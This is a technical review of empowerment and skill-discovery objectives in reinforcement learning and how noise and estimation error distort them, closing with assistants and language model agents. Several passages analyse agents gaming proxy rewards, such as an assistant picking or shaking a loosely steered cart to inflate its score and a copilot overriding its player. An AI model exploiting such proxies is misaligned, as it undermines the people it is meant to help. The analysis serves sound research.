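Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, apply empowerment to assistance. Most assistants try to infer what a person wants, and they can do harm when they guess wrong. Du and colleagues instead reward the assistant for increasing the person's empowerment:

R = R_original + c × E_human

where R_original covers general aims such as avoiding collisions, and c sets the weight on empowerment.

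Estimating empowerment was too slow for an assistant that learns while a person is using it. Du and colleagues therefore simulate a few random sequences of actions from the current state and take the variance of the final states. The law of total variance splits this into two parts:

Var(S') = Var(E[S'|A]) + E[Var(S'|A)]

The score combines the variation that different actions cause on average with the variation that remains once the action is known. Noise increases the second of these and so raises the score, although it lowers empowerment. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their substitute assumes uniform noise and a strong signal, and that it is sensitive to noise that varies between states.

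Suppose an assistant can give its user a cart with precise steering or one with loose steering, and their variances match those of the quiet and noisy states compared earlier. The loose cart has about four times the total variance, so an assistant that maximises spread would choose it and leave the user with almost no control. The assistant could raise its score further by shaking the cart, if its simulations included the shaking.

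Variance can be a misleading measure of control even without noise, because it depends more on how far apart the possible end points are than on how many there are. Two end points 10 metres apart have a variance of 25 and offer 1 bit of control, whereas a hundred distinguishable points spread evenly over 5 metres have a variance of about 2.1 and offer 6.6 bits.

In the first experiment, heavy blocks trapped a simulated person in a grid, and an assistant could move the blocks. Du and colleagues tested the variance and also the logarithm of the number of distinct end states, for both the person and the blocks, over 1,000 sampled trajectories. If those trajectories include the assistant's moves, block movements that only the assistant can make are counted as the person's.

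When the person was surrounded in the centre of the grid, they reached the goal in all 100 trials under both measures, in an average of 4.8 steps with the count and 6.7 with the variance. An assistant that inferred the goal from two candidates needed only 2.6 steps when the true goal was one of them, but its success rate fell to 55 per cent when the true goal was neither.

In the second experiment, twenty people played Lunar Lander with a learned copilot. The player has to land a spacecraft between two flags. The copilot's bonus was the variance of the lander's final position over ten random trajectories. The bonus raised the rate of successful landings from 17 to 33 per cent, mainly because the copilot steadied the craft. When the bonus had too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered.

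Du and colleagues did not vary the noise between states in either experiment, so their results support spread as a substitute only where its assumptions roughly hold. Ten trajectories also give only a rough estimate, since the standard error of the variance is about 47 per cent of its value for a Gaussian spread. The usual sample variance is correct on average, unlike the plug-in estimate of mutual information, but the variance it estimates includes the noise.

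*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) points out that earlier work on such assistants mostly considers one assistant and one user, sometimes with adversaries. Helping the user can leave a bystander in a position where every action leads to the same result. A spread-based reward also counts the bystander's unpredictable movements as the user's control if the measured state includes the bystander's position.

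### Distance, with and without a skill

Rewarding raw distance between successive states, ‖s' − s‖, has the same fault as spread, and the reward depends heavily on how the state is encoded. An agent that pulls a different lever every time earns 1.41 per step, slightly more than the 1.34 it would earn from the four-pixel screen. A screen with 100 random pixels would give about 7, and even a ticking clock would give some reward.

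LSD, or Lipschitz-constrained Skill Discovery, the 2022 method of Park, Choi and colleagues, avoids this by checking whether the movement matches the skill. A skill here is a vector z that the program draws before the episode, and a learned function φ turns each state into a vector of the same length. The derivation starts with a decoder that guesses z from the change in φ between the first state s₀ and the last state s_T. If the decoder is Gaussian with unit variance, its average log-probability is, up to a constant,

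E[(φ(s_T) − φ(s₀))·z] − ½ E‖φ(s_T) − φ(s₀)‖²

The first term rewards movement in the direction of the skill, and the second penalises long movements. LSD keeps the first and replaces the second with a constraint:

‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖ for all states x and y

The constraint prevents φ from growing forever while the robot stands still, so the robot can keep increasing its reward only by travelling further. The reward for each step is (φ(s') − φ(s))·z, and over an episode these rewards add up to the first term above.

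The noisy screen produces zero reward on average because the skills z average to zero and the program draws them independently of the noise. If φ changes only because the image changes, the average reward is E[φ(s') − φ(s)]·E[z] = 0.

The protection also covers states that mix control with noise. Suppose the final state has a controllable part X and an image N that is independent of X and z together. Let φ̄(x) be the average of φ(x,n) over all images. Then

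E[φ(X,N)·z] = E[φ̄(X)·z]

and φ̄ obeys the same constraint as φ, because averaging cannot increase the distance between two points. Any score that φ can achieve with the screen, φ̄ can achieve without it. Moving the screen into the lever room therefore leaves the best score at 0.75, just as it leaves exact empowerment at 2 bits.

*METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) presents this kind of reward as a simplified form of the Wasserstein dependency measure. That measure is the smallest average distance probability would have to move to make states and skills independent. Like mutual information, it is zero when they are independent, but it also depends on how far apart the states that different skills reach are. METRA replaces ordinary distance with temporal distance, the minimum number of steps between two states, because distances between pixel values are a poor measure of how far a robot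 has gone. The argument for φ̄ still holds if the screen draws a new image at every step.

Predictable change that no skill affects also earns no reward. A clock advances equally under every skill, so its contribution averages to zero. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025) suggests that training on the METRA reward is less likely to exploit a time variable than a robot's global position, which has no upper limit.

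### What the distance reward leaves out

A reward for the average distance a skill moves an agent gives noise no credit, but it doesn't subtract the noise term as mutual information does. Suppose two skills move an agent 100 metres east or west on average, but wind scatters its final position with a standard deviation of 1,000 metres. Two other skills move it 10 metres east or west with a scatter of 1 metre. The distance reward is 100 for the first pair and 10 for the second, while the mutual information between skill and final position is about 0.007 bits for the first pair and 1 bit for the second. An agent with the distance reward would therefore choose the windy place, where an observer could hardly tell which skill it was using.

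The analysis of Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024), in *Can a MISL Fly?*, helps to locate the missing term. With Δφ for φ(s') − φ(s), they consider a contrastive lower bound on mutual information:

I(S,S';Z) ≥ E[Δφ·z] − E[log E exp(Δφ·z')]

where z' is a skill drawn independently. They show that METRA's training of φ approximates this bound, while the reward for the policy keeps only E[Δφ·z]. The omitted term cannot be negative, since z' averages to zero, and it becomes larger as the movements become longer, whether a skill or the wind causes them. Zheng and colleagues argue that leaving it out encourages exploration. It also removes the charge for scatter.

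They conclude that mutual information plus an exploration term can largely explain METRA's success. Their simpler algorithm, which learns φ from the bound, performed comparably to METRA on six control tasks. This weakens the claim that skill learning has to abandon mutual information, though both sides agree that maximizing mutual information alone produces too little exploration.

### Learned distances and chance correlations

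Park, Lee and colleagues (2023) observe in *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* that LSD often learns to move a robot's arm but ignores the object in front of it, because moving the arm already covers plenty of distance. Their method, Controllability-aware Skill Discovery (CSD), replaces the distance in the constraint with one based on −log q(s'|s), where q is a Gaussian model of the state changes that the current skills usually produce. Rare changes therefore count as long distances. As the robot masters a change, that change becomes common and its distance shrinks, so the robot moves on to something harder.

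In a simulated kitchen with thirteen tasks, such as opening a microwave or lifting a kettle, CSD discovered ten on average, compared with four for DIAYN and two for LSD. In three other robot-arm environments, CSD was the only one of the four methods tested that learned to move objects without a hint about which part of the state mattered.

But the distance does not distinguish changes that are rare because the robot has not yet learned to cause them from changes that are rare because they happen by luck. Rare, irreversible accidents are a bigger problem than constant static, because the model fits a high variance to static, which shrinks its distances. If a light bulb burns out in one of every thousand steps, the fitted Gaussian gives that change a distance of about 1,000.

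With exact averages, the bulb still adds no reward, because it burns out equally often under every skill. But in a log of 2,000 steps, it might burn out only twice. If there are two equally likely skills, +1 and −1, there is an even chance that both burnouts happen under the same one. A flexible φ can then jump by 1,000 in that skill's direction at each burnout, which gives an average reward of 1 per step for an event that no skill affects.

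A bulb that only flashed would be less of a problem, because the constraint in effect uses the shorter of the distances in the two directions, and going dark again after a flash is predictable. Park and colleagues acknowledge as a limit of CSD that this symmetry may be unsuitable where many changes are irreversible.

METRA can exaggerate rare changes too. Its constraint should limit φ to a change of 1 between any two neighbouring states, but as Zheng and colleagues point out, the algorithm limits only the average squared change. A transition that occurs 1 per cent of the time could therefore change φ by 10 if φ stayed constant everywhere else.

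Chance correlations can produce false rewards even with LSD's fixed distance. Suppose a screen has 400 independent pixels, each with a variance of 1, and starts every episode blank. The skill is +1 or −1, and φ is a weighted sum of the pixels whose squared weights add up to 1. After 100 episodes, the φ that best fits those episodes earns an average reward of about 2 from noise, because some combination of pixels will have matched the skills by chance. A real lever that moves a pointer one unit in the direction of the skill earns 1. With 10,000 episodes, the false reward falls to about 0.2. The same φ earns zero on average on fresh episodes, so scoring each episode before training on it would remove the error, as it does for decoders.

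A further safeguard is that the rewards add up to the net change over an episode, so flicker in the middle cancels and only the first and last images matter, whereas raw distance rewards every flicker.

The published tests provide little evidence about screens. Park, Rybkin and Levine compared METRA with eleven other methods, and only METRA learned varied locomotion from camera images of a quadruped and a humanoid. They coloured the floor so that the images showed the robot's position, and they assumed fixed, fully observable dynamics. In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025), METRA failed on a more complex humanoid unless it received recorded data or a restricted set of variables to focus on.

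More direct evidence about noise comes from *Unsupervised Skill Discovery as Exploration for Learning Agile Locomotion* (2025), which reports that heavy observation noise made skill discovery unstable and attributes this to noise obscuring the differences between states that the diversity reward relies on. The remedy was to learn the skills with little noise and add more afterwards. In this case, noise hid the agent's real control and did not attract the agent.

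A designer who already knows what to exclude can build that knowledge into the distance. *Do's and Don'ts* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) trains a network on as few as eight videos of desirable and undesirable behaviour and uses its output as the distance. If the network gave changes on a screen a distance near zero, φ could hardly respond to them. This would work for a known distraction, but the agent would not have discovered what it can control.

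### Penalties for changing other things

Some methods train an agent to control one variable and leave the others alone, so they must define which changes to penalize. *Disentangled Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2024), by Hu and colleagues, rewards the mutual information between part of a skill and its target variable, and subtracts the mutual information between that part and all other variables. A screen of random images that the agent does not affect adds nothing to either term, so the agent receives no penalty for it.

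Colaço Carr, Sun and Allen (2025), in *Focused Skill Discovery*, object that this penalty can miss damage. If every skill for moving a robot's gripper knocks over the same cup of coffee, the state of the cup does not help identify which skill the robot used, so the penalty is zero. They instead penalise any difference between the start and end of a skill in variables that the skill is not supposed to change.

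This catches the spilled coffee but also counts changes the agent did not cause. With a sixteen-image screen in the room, the final image differs from the first with probability 15/16, whatever the agent does. If every skill runs for a fixed time in front of the screen, the expected penalty is the same for all of them and does not affect learning. But if the agent can decide when to stop, it can lower its expected penalty by waiting until the first image returns, which happens within twenty steps about 72 per cent of the time. If the measured state includes only what the agent can see, it can also lower the penalty by avoiding rooms where things change on their own.

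Colaço Carr and colleagues tested both approaches in three grid worlds where the agent's moves sometimes went astray. The tools, plants and mud changed only when the agent reached them, so a change in any of these variables was good evidence that the agent had caused it. Chains of focused skills reached about three times as many states as equally long chains of unfocused ones. Only focused skills could fetch treasure from a patch of mud without leaving too many muddy cells. A variable that changed on its own would have been a harder test of the penalty, because before-and-after differences do not show whether the change would have happened without the agent.

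## Methods built for noisy worlds, 2024 to 2026

The move to coverage rested partly on a belief that mutual information leads only to small sets of skills. In *Representation Learning and Skill Discovery with Empowerment*, Levy, Allievi and Konidaris (2025) blame the small sets on how earlier methods estimated mutual information. They argue that the decoder badly underestimated it for any set of skills that differed from the current one, so the agent had little incentive to change its skills. Levy's group had introduced a remedy, Skillset Empowerment, in 2024, and tested it and its successors in worlds full of noise that the agent could not control.

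### A decoder for every candidate

Gregor and colleagues, like most who followed them, alternate between fitting a decoder to the agent's current skills and improving the skills with that decoder held fixed. Suppose the agent in the lever room has four skills, two that pull the first lever and two that pull the second. A decoder trained on this behaviour can narrow each lamp down to two skills, so the bound is 2 − 1 = 1 bit. The other two lamps never lit during training, so suppose the decoder gives every skill a probability of ¼ when one of them lights. Now one skill from each pair switches to its own unused lever. All four skills are distinct and the true value rises to 2 bits, but the average log-probability under the old decoder is −1.5, so the bound drops to 0.5 bits.

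*Hierarchical Empowerment* describes a similar trap at the start of training, when every skill ends near the starting point and no skill is rewarded more than another. Its solution is a decoder that needs no training. Each skill is a target location, the decoder is a Gaussian of fixed width σ centred on wherever the agent ends up, and the program learns how wide a range of targets to attempt. Noise lowers the estimate this decoder gives. If the targets include a pixel that flickers with variance v whatever the agent does, that pixel contributes at most −0.18 − v/(2σ²) nats for any range the program sets. With v at 4σ², the loss is at least 2.18 nats, which exceeds the 1.39 nats available from the lever room.

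Skillset Empowerment keeps a trained decoder but fits it to each candidate set of skills. The vector θ holds the weights of the network that carries out the skills. A second network proposes a θ for each starting observation o₀, the program simulates the skills that θ produces, and a decoder q(z|o₀,θ,oₙ) learns to identify those skills from the final observation oₙ. The resulting bound is the reward for proposing θ. In the lever example, the new skills would get their full 2 bits.

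The method requires a lot of computation because θ can contain thousands of weights. No practical decoder could take them all as input, so the program varies one weight at a time and holds the others fixed. Each weight has its own decoder and its own critic, a network that learns how the score depends on that weight, and the program trains all of these pairs in parallel. It also needs a model of the world to predict what would happen under skills the agent has never tried.

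The 2025 experiments include two pairs of rooms, and the rooms within each pair differ only in noise. In one pair the agent observes its position, with or without two extra numbers drawn at random. In the other it sees a 32-by-32 image of a white agent on a background that is either black or made of random dark shades. The noise hides nothing, so exact empowerment is the same within each pair and any drop in the score is an error of the method. The table gives scores in nats for skills of seven actions.

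| Method | Position only | Position and random numbers | Plain image | Image with random background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method, with a learned encoder | 8.0 | 7.6 | 5.7 | 4.7 |
| Policy receives raw observations | 7.7 | 4.6 | not tested | not tested |
| Encoder fixed at random | 7.5 | 4.4 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Decoder not fitted to each candidate | 4.1 | 3.6 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Explicit skills of Gregor and colleagues | 4.1 | 4.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

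Fitting the decoder to each candidate raises the score by roughly a factor of two or more, which supports Levy's diagnosis, but it doesn't protect against noise on its own. When the policy received raw observations, the agent lost 3.1 nats, or about 95 per cent of its distinguishable skills, after two random numbers were added. Most of the protection came from an encoder, trained on the same objective, that summarises the starting observation before the policy receives it. Levy and colleagues suggest that the encoder helps by separating observations that are close together but require different skills.

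A theorem extending Capdepuy's work on the value of knowing the starting state proves that an encoder cannot raise average empowerment by merging observations that imply different futures. The benchmark is therefore a summary that keeps everything relevant to the next observation. That summary leaves out static that is redrawn at every step but includes a picture that stays on the screen, because the picture predicts the next one. An encoder could also drop the lasting picture without losing any empowerment, so the theorem does not determine whether training will find an encoder that keeps the picture or one that drops it.

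### Predicting a code in place of the world

A simulator of a noisy screen has to generate the images, even though they have nothing to do with control. Levy's group therefore developed Latent-Predictive Empowerment, which only has to predict a short code for the outcome when it scores a candidate set of skills.

1. The program draws a skill Z, and the policy turns it into a fixed sequence of actions A.
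2. A predictive model receives the starting state and the actions, and gives a distribution p(L|s,A) over codes L. It does not receive the outcome.
3. An encoder receives the real final state S' from the agent's records and gives its own distribution e(L|s,S').
4. A decoder tries to identify the skill from a code drawn from the predictive model.
5. The score is the information between skill and code, minus the average divergence between the two distributions over codes:

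J = I(Z;L) − E[KL(p(L|s,A) ‖ e(L|s,S'))]

Without the penalty, the predictive model could give every action a different code whether or not the actions did anything. In the screen room, the first term would then be 2 bits. But the encoder receives only an image, which is equally likely after all four actions, so the best it can do is spread its probability evenly over the four codes. The divergence is then log₂ 4, or 2 bits, which cancels the first term and makes J zero. In the lever room, the lamp reveals the action, so the encoder can reproduce the code exactly. The penalty is then zero and J is 2 bits.

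The same cancellation holds in general if the averages are exact and each skill is one fixed sequence of actions. The best encoder returns, for each final state, the average of the predictions for the actions that could have led there. The penalty is then I(A;L|S'), with the starting state understood throughout. Since the code depends on the outcome only through the actions,

J = I(A;L) − I(A;L|S') = I(L;S') ≤ I(A;S')

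A worse encoder or decoder can only lower J, so uncontrollable noise cannot raise it above the true information. J equals the true information if every action sequence gets its own code. In practice, both distributions over codes are Gaussian during policy training. A single Gaussian cannot represent four separate codes, so the penalty is too large and J is too low.

The original proof instead compares the two objectives only at their maximum. It shows that J and the true mutual information share a best policy if, among other things, there is a finite limit to how sharply a code can identify a skill and some set of skills reaches that limit. The second assumption is more realistic when the range of skills is small. With a large range, there may not be enough distinct states to keep the skills apart.

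A separate step adjusts the range of skills using only the information term. In this step, a predictive model that gave redundant actions different codes would make the agent seem to have more skills than it does. To avoid this, the program first trains a new, more flexible predictive model to match the encoder. Small samples remain a problem, because an encoder can memorise noisy images just as a decoder can.

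The method also underestimates control over long horizons in random worlds because the actions in each skill are open-loop. This weakness led Gregor and colleagues to use closed-loop skills.

### Random rooms and QR codes

The group tested Latent-Predictive Empowerment in two kinds of noisy world. In the first, an agent moves around four identical rooms, and after each action it lands at the corresponding point in a random room. It can control its position within a room but not which room it is in. In the second, the agent moves across a coloured QR code in which every pixel changes after each action. It observes a 12-by-12 colour image, which amounts to 432 numbers. Each world also has a version where the agent can carry an object. A fifth test used mountain car, a standard problem without randomness in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to climb a hill.

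The comparison methods were three versions of Skillset Empowerment. The first used the true simulator. The second learned a simulator with a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network trained to generate realistic examples. The third predicted codes with BYOL, which trains a predictor to match an encoder while the encoder slowly follows the predictor. The table gives the average size, in nats, of the learned skill sets over five runs.

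| World | Latent-predictive | True simulator | VAE simulator | BYOL codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms, moving | 6.5 | 5.1 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| Four rooms, carrying | 8.6 | 8.7 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| QR code, moving | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| QR code, carrying | 6.5 | 6.0 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| Mountain car | 6.1 | 6.1 | 6.0 | 4.4 |

In QR-code navigation, 4.2 nats corresponds to about 67 distinguishable skills, 3.5 to 33, 2.4 to 11 and 0.8 to about two. The VAE version did as well as the others in mountain car, so its failures elsewhere probably come from the noise. It couldn't reproduce random QR codes, or a position that could be in any of four separate rooms, accurately enough to distinguish the skills. BYOL has the further problem that nothing in its training forces different states to have different codes, and it fell behind in mountain car too.

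The noise hid control that the agent really had from the weak versions, just as static hides the lamps from a half-trained decoder. These versions reported small skill sets. If they had mistaken the QR codes for control, they would have reported enormous ones, because there are so many possible images.

All the scores are variational estimates of I(Z;Sₙ), with no exact values to check them against, so a low score could mean that the agent learned few skills or that the decoder failed to recognise them. The latent method's lead over the true simulator in QR-code navigation reflects how well training went, because a latent code cannot contain more information about the skills than the world does. Plots of where individual skills ended give some independent support. In the noisy worlds, each skill targeted a particular position within a room or on the QR code, and together the skills covered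 nearly all the reachable positions.

Each score was also measured from a single starting state, and the agents never had to choose between a noisy place and a quiet one. The experiments therefore test whether an estimator can find control amid noise, but not where an agent would go if it used the estimate as a reward.

### Removing the noise first

The other remedy is to filter the observations before estimating empowerment. A program learns an encoder that keeps the endogenous state, which is whatever the agent's actions affect and whatever influences the results of those actions. The program then calculates empowerment from the encoded states. A perfect filter would remove the million-image screen from a short log, along with the 2 bits of false control in the plug-in estimate.

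The main tool is the inverse model, which predicts an action from the observations before and after it. Like the 2015 decoder, inverse models ignore images that are independent of the action, but they can also discard too much. *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (2022) illustrates this with six states in a ring, where one action moves the agent forward and the other moves it back. If an encoder gives each pair of opposite states the same code, the three resulting codes still reveal which action caused each step. Training then has no prediction error to correct, even though the codes do not distinguish opposite sides of the ring.

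The method in that paper, AC-State, instead predicts the first action from two observations k steps apart. Suppose the agent can also stay put. In three steps it can get from state 1 to the opposite state only by moving in the same direction each time, so its first action must have been a move. If it ends up back at state 1, its first action was to stay put in three of the seven action sequences that return it there. An encoder that merges the two states can't use this difference to predict the first action, so training will separate them.

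Looking further ahead does not help in the ring as originally described, where the agent cannot stay put. Every move switches between odd-numbered and even-numbered states, so k, which the model receives, determines which of two opposite states the agent can have reached. If the agent moves at random, the three merged codes predict its first action as well as the six true states do, for any k.

The formal guarantee excludes cases like this. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) lists its conditions:

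- The endogenous states are finite in number.
- So are the actions.
- Endogenous transitions are deterministic.
- The noise does not depend on the actions.
- The agent can get between any two endogenous states within some number of steps D, and its behaviour mixes well, which random moves around an even ring do not.
- The model looks at least D steps ahead, and among the encoders that predict equally well, training selects the one with the fewest codes.

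*Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* (2021) gives guarantees for an earlier algorithm of this family in nearly deterministic worlds, but leaves the general random case open. *Sensorimotor World Models* uses a single-step model in continuous worlds and does not claim that those guarantees carry over.

The room with both levers and a screen meets these conditions. After filtering, only the four lamps remain, and the old counting shortcut gives the exact value of 2 bits, where it gave 6 with the screen included. Where the conditions fail, filtering may not be enough:

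- Levers that slip are random in their effect, so the count is too high even with a perfect filter.
- The button that switches a still screen to a random image creates noise that depends on the action. To recognise a press, the model has to notice that the picture has changed, which means telling all sixteen images apart. The filter keeps them all, and the count is 4 bits where the right answer is 1.
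- The coin that decides whether the agent's choice lights a lamp is beyond the agent's control but affects what its action does. A filter that removed the coin because the agent cannot influence it would reduce empowerment from 1 bit to zero.

Filters also depend on how the agent collected its data. In *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026) added one random number to a two-dimensional maze and trained AC-State on recordings of agents whose movements depended on that number to different degrees. When behaviour was 95 per cent independent of the noise, the learned representation largely ignored it. As independence fell to 60 and then 20 per cent, the representation included more of the noise, so the filter has the same problem that arises when actions copy the screen.

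They also tested bisimulation, which groups states that lead to similar rewards now and later. It filtered out noise that was new at every step but not noise that persisted. Its learned world model could predict persistent noise from one step to the next, so two states that differed only in their noise appeared to have different futures.

### Empowerment as its own filter

Bastankhah and colleagues propose that an agent trained to maximise empowerment can produce the clean data that a filter needs. They divide the state into a part y that the agent controls, a part w that it does not control but that affects y, and a part e that it does not control and that does not affect y. In the earlier examples, the lamp is y, the coin is w and the screen is e. They prove that at least one optimal set of skills ignores e, because the screen can only serve as a source of random numbers for a policy that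 controls the lamps. The agent could do at least as well by fixing the most favourable sequence in advance.

A best set of skills could still depend on the screen. For example, two skills might light the same lamps equally often, even if only one uses the picture to choose its actions. To exclude such skills, the theory assumes that the agent chooses the simplest of equally good policies and that the decoder's representations of states contain no unnecessary detail. It also assumes that the agent observes the full state.

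Neither form of simplicity was an explicit goal in the experiments. They used METRA, the distance-based method from the previous section, and added noise that persisted over time but did not affect the agent. A point in a maze had 2 real coordinates and 5 noisy ones, a four-legged robot had 29 and 10, and a simulated kitchen combined a 64-by-64 colour image with a 10-by-10 patch of noise. In all three, the representation varied more with the real variables than with the noise, by a factor of roughly a thousand or more. This remained true in the maze with larger networks and skills of 16 dimensions instead of 2. An agent that later learned a task from these representations earned much more reward than one that learned from the raw, noisy observations.

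This is the first direct test of METRA with uncontrollable variation, and the result agrees with the argument that such variation adds no reward on average. The test measures what the representation responds to, but not whether any estimate of empowerment is right. The noise also did not move the agent. METRA's reward is most misleading when noise does move the agent, because the reward includes no penalty for random scatter in the outcomes.

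A calculation in the same paper shows how a representation can hide an agent's control. From one state, the agent can choose between two others, b and c, which offer the same options afterwards. A code that records only what the agent can do next makes b and c identical, so the decoder cannot recover the agent's choice, and empowerment at the first state falls from 0.69 nats (1 bit) to zero. Bastankhah and colleagues therefore recommend separate codes for where a skill starts and where it ends, while METRA and related methods use the same code for both.

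### Larger worlds, assistants and language models

*Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the most recent attempt to use empowerment in large worlds, removes much of the noise by hand. It trains one policy to carry out skills and another to reach places where the skills are easy to tell apart. In each episode the second policy acts first, and then the agent executes a random skill from the state it has reached. The method estimates a state's empowerment as the average predicted score of skills that start there. Exact scores would give a lower bound on empowerment, but the predictions come from a trained network and can be too high, as with the 2015 method.

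In Crafter, a simplified Minecraft-style survival game, the agents unlocked seven or eight of 22 achievements per episode without any external reward. The best earlier method of intrinsic exploration had reached about 5.5 with the same amount of training. The agents made tools, fought off enemies and, early in training, built shelters from plants and crafting tables. But Ji and colleagues measured empowerment only over the agent's inventory, not the full observation of 1,345 numbers. An enemy that wanders at random therefore counts only if it affects what the agent can collect. Similarly, they measured empowerment only over the ball's position in a football task and the positions of three cubes in a building task.

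They explain that without this choice, an agent can gain empowerment from variables that it controls but that do not matter, for instance by learning skills that lower its own health. This problem is separate from noise, and exact empowerment does not solve it. When they measured all 42 variables of a simulated ant, one version of the decoder fitted tiny movements, and the estimate rose without any useful behaviour. Some of that rise may have been real control, because perfect simulated sensors make even tiny movements distinguishable, as they did with DIAYN's postures. None of the main experiments added uncontrollable variation to the measured variables, so the results are better evidence that the method scales than that it resists noise.

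The same issue arises when an assistant is trained to increase a person's control. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024), the successor to AvE, trains an assistant to increase the influence of the person's actions on what happens. Exact mutual information would correct AvE's preference for the cart with loose steering. A contrastive estimate keeps this advantage only if its network does not memorise its training data. If it did, an assistant could again raise its score by shaking the cart, this time because every outcome would be unique. A useful test must therefore let the assistant add noise and compute its score on fresh data.

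*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) proposes using empowerment to evaluate language model agents. Its method, EELMA, scores an agent by the mutual information between the agent's actions and later states, such as web pages or the contents of a code editor, to detect capabilities that tests with fixed goals would miss. Because the score depends on what the agent does, it is closer to what Ji and colleagues call effective empowerment than to channel capacity, so a capable agent that always makes the same choice would score zero.

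Web pages vary in many ways that an agent does not control, and a language model chooses its actions by reading them. Suppose an agent chooses which of several dead links to click based on a headline that stays on display. If the estimator's summary of the starting page omits the headline, the clicks will appear to have influence, just like the actions that copied the screen. Replacing some of the agent's clicks with random ones would expose this error, because the random clicks should show no influence. Adding irrelevant text that changes at random would not expose it.
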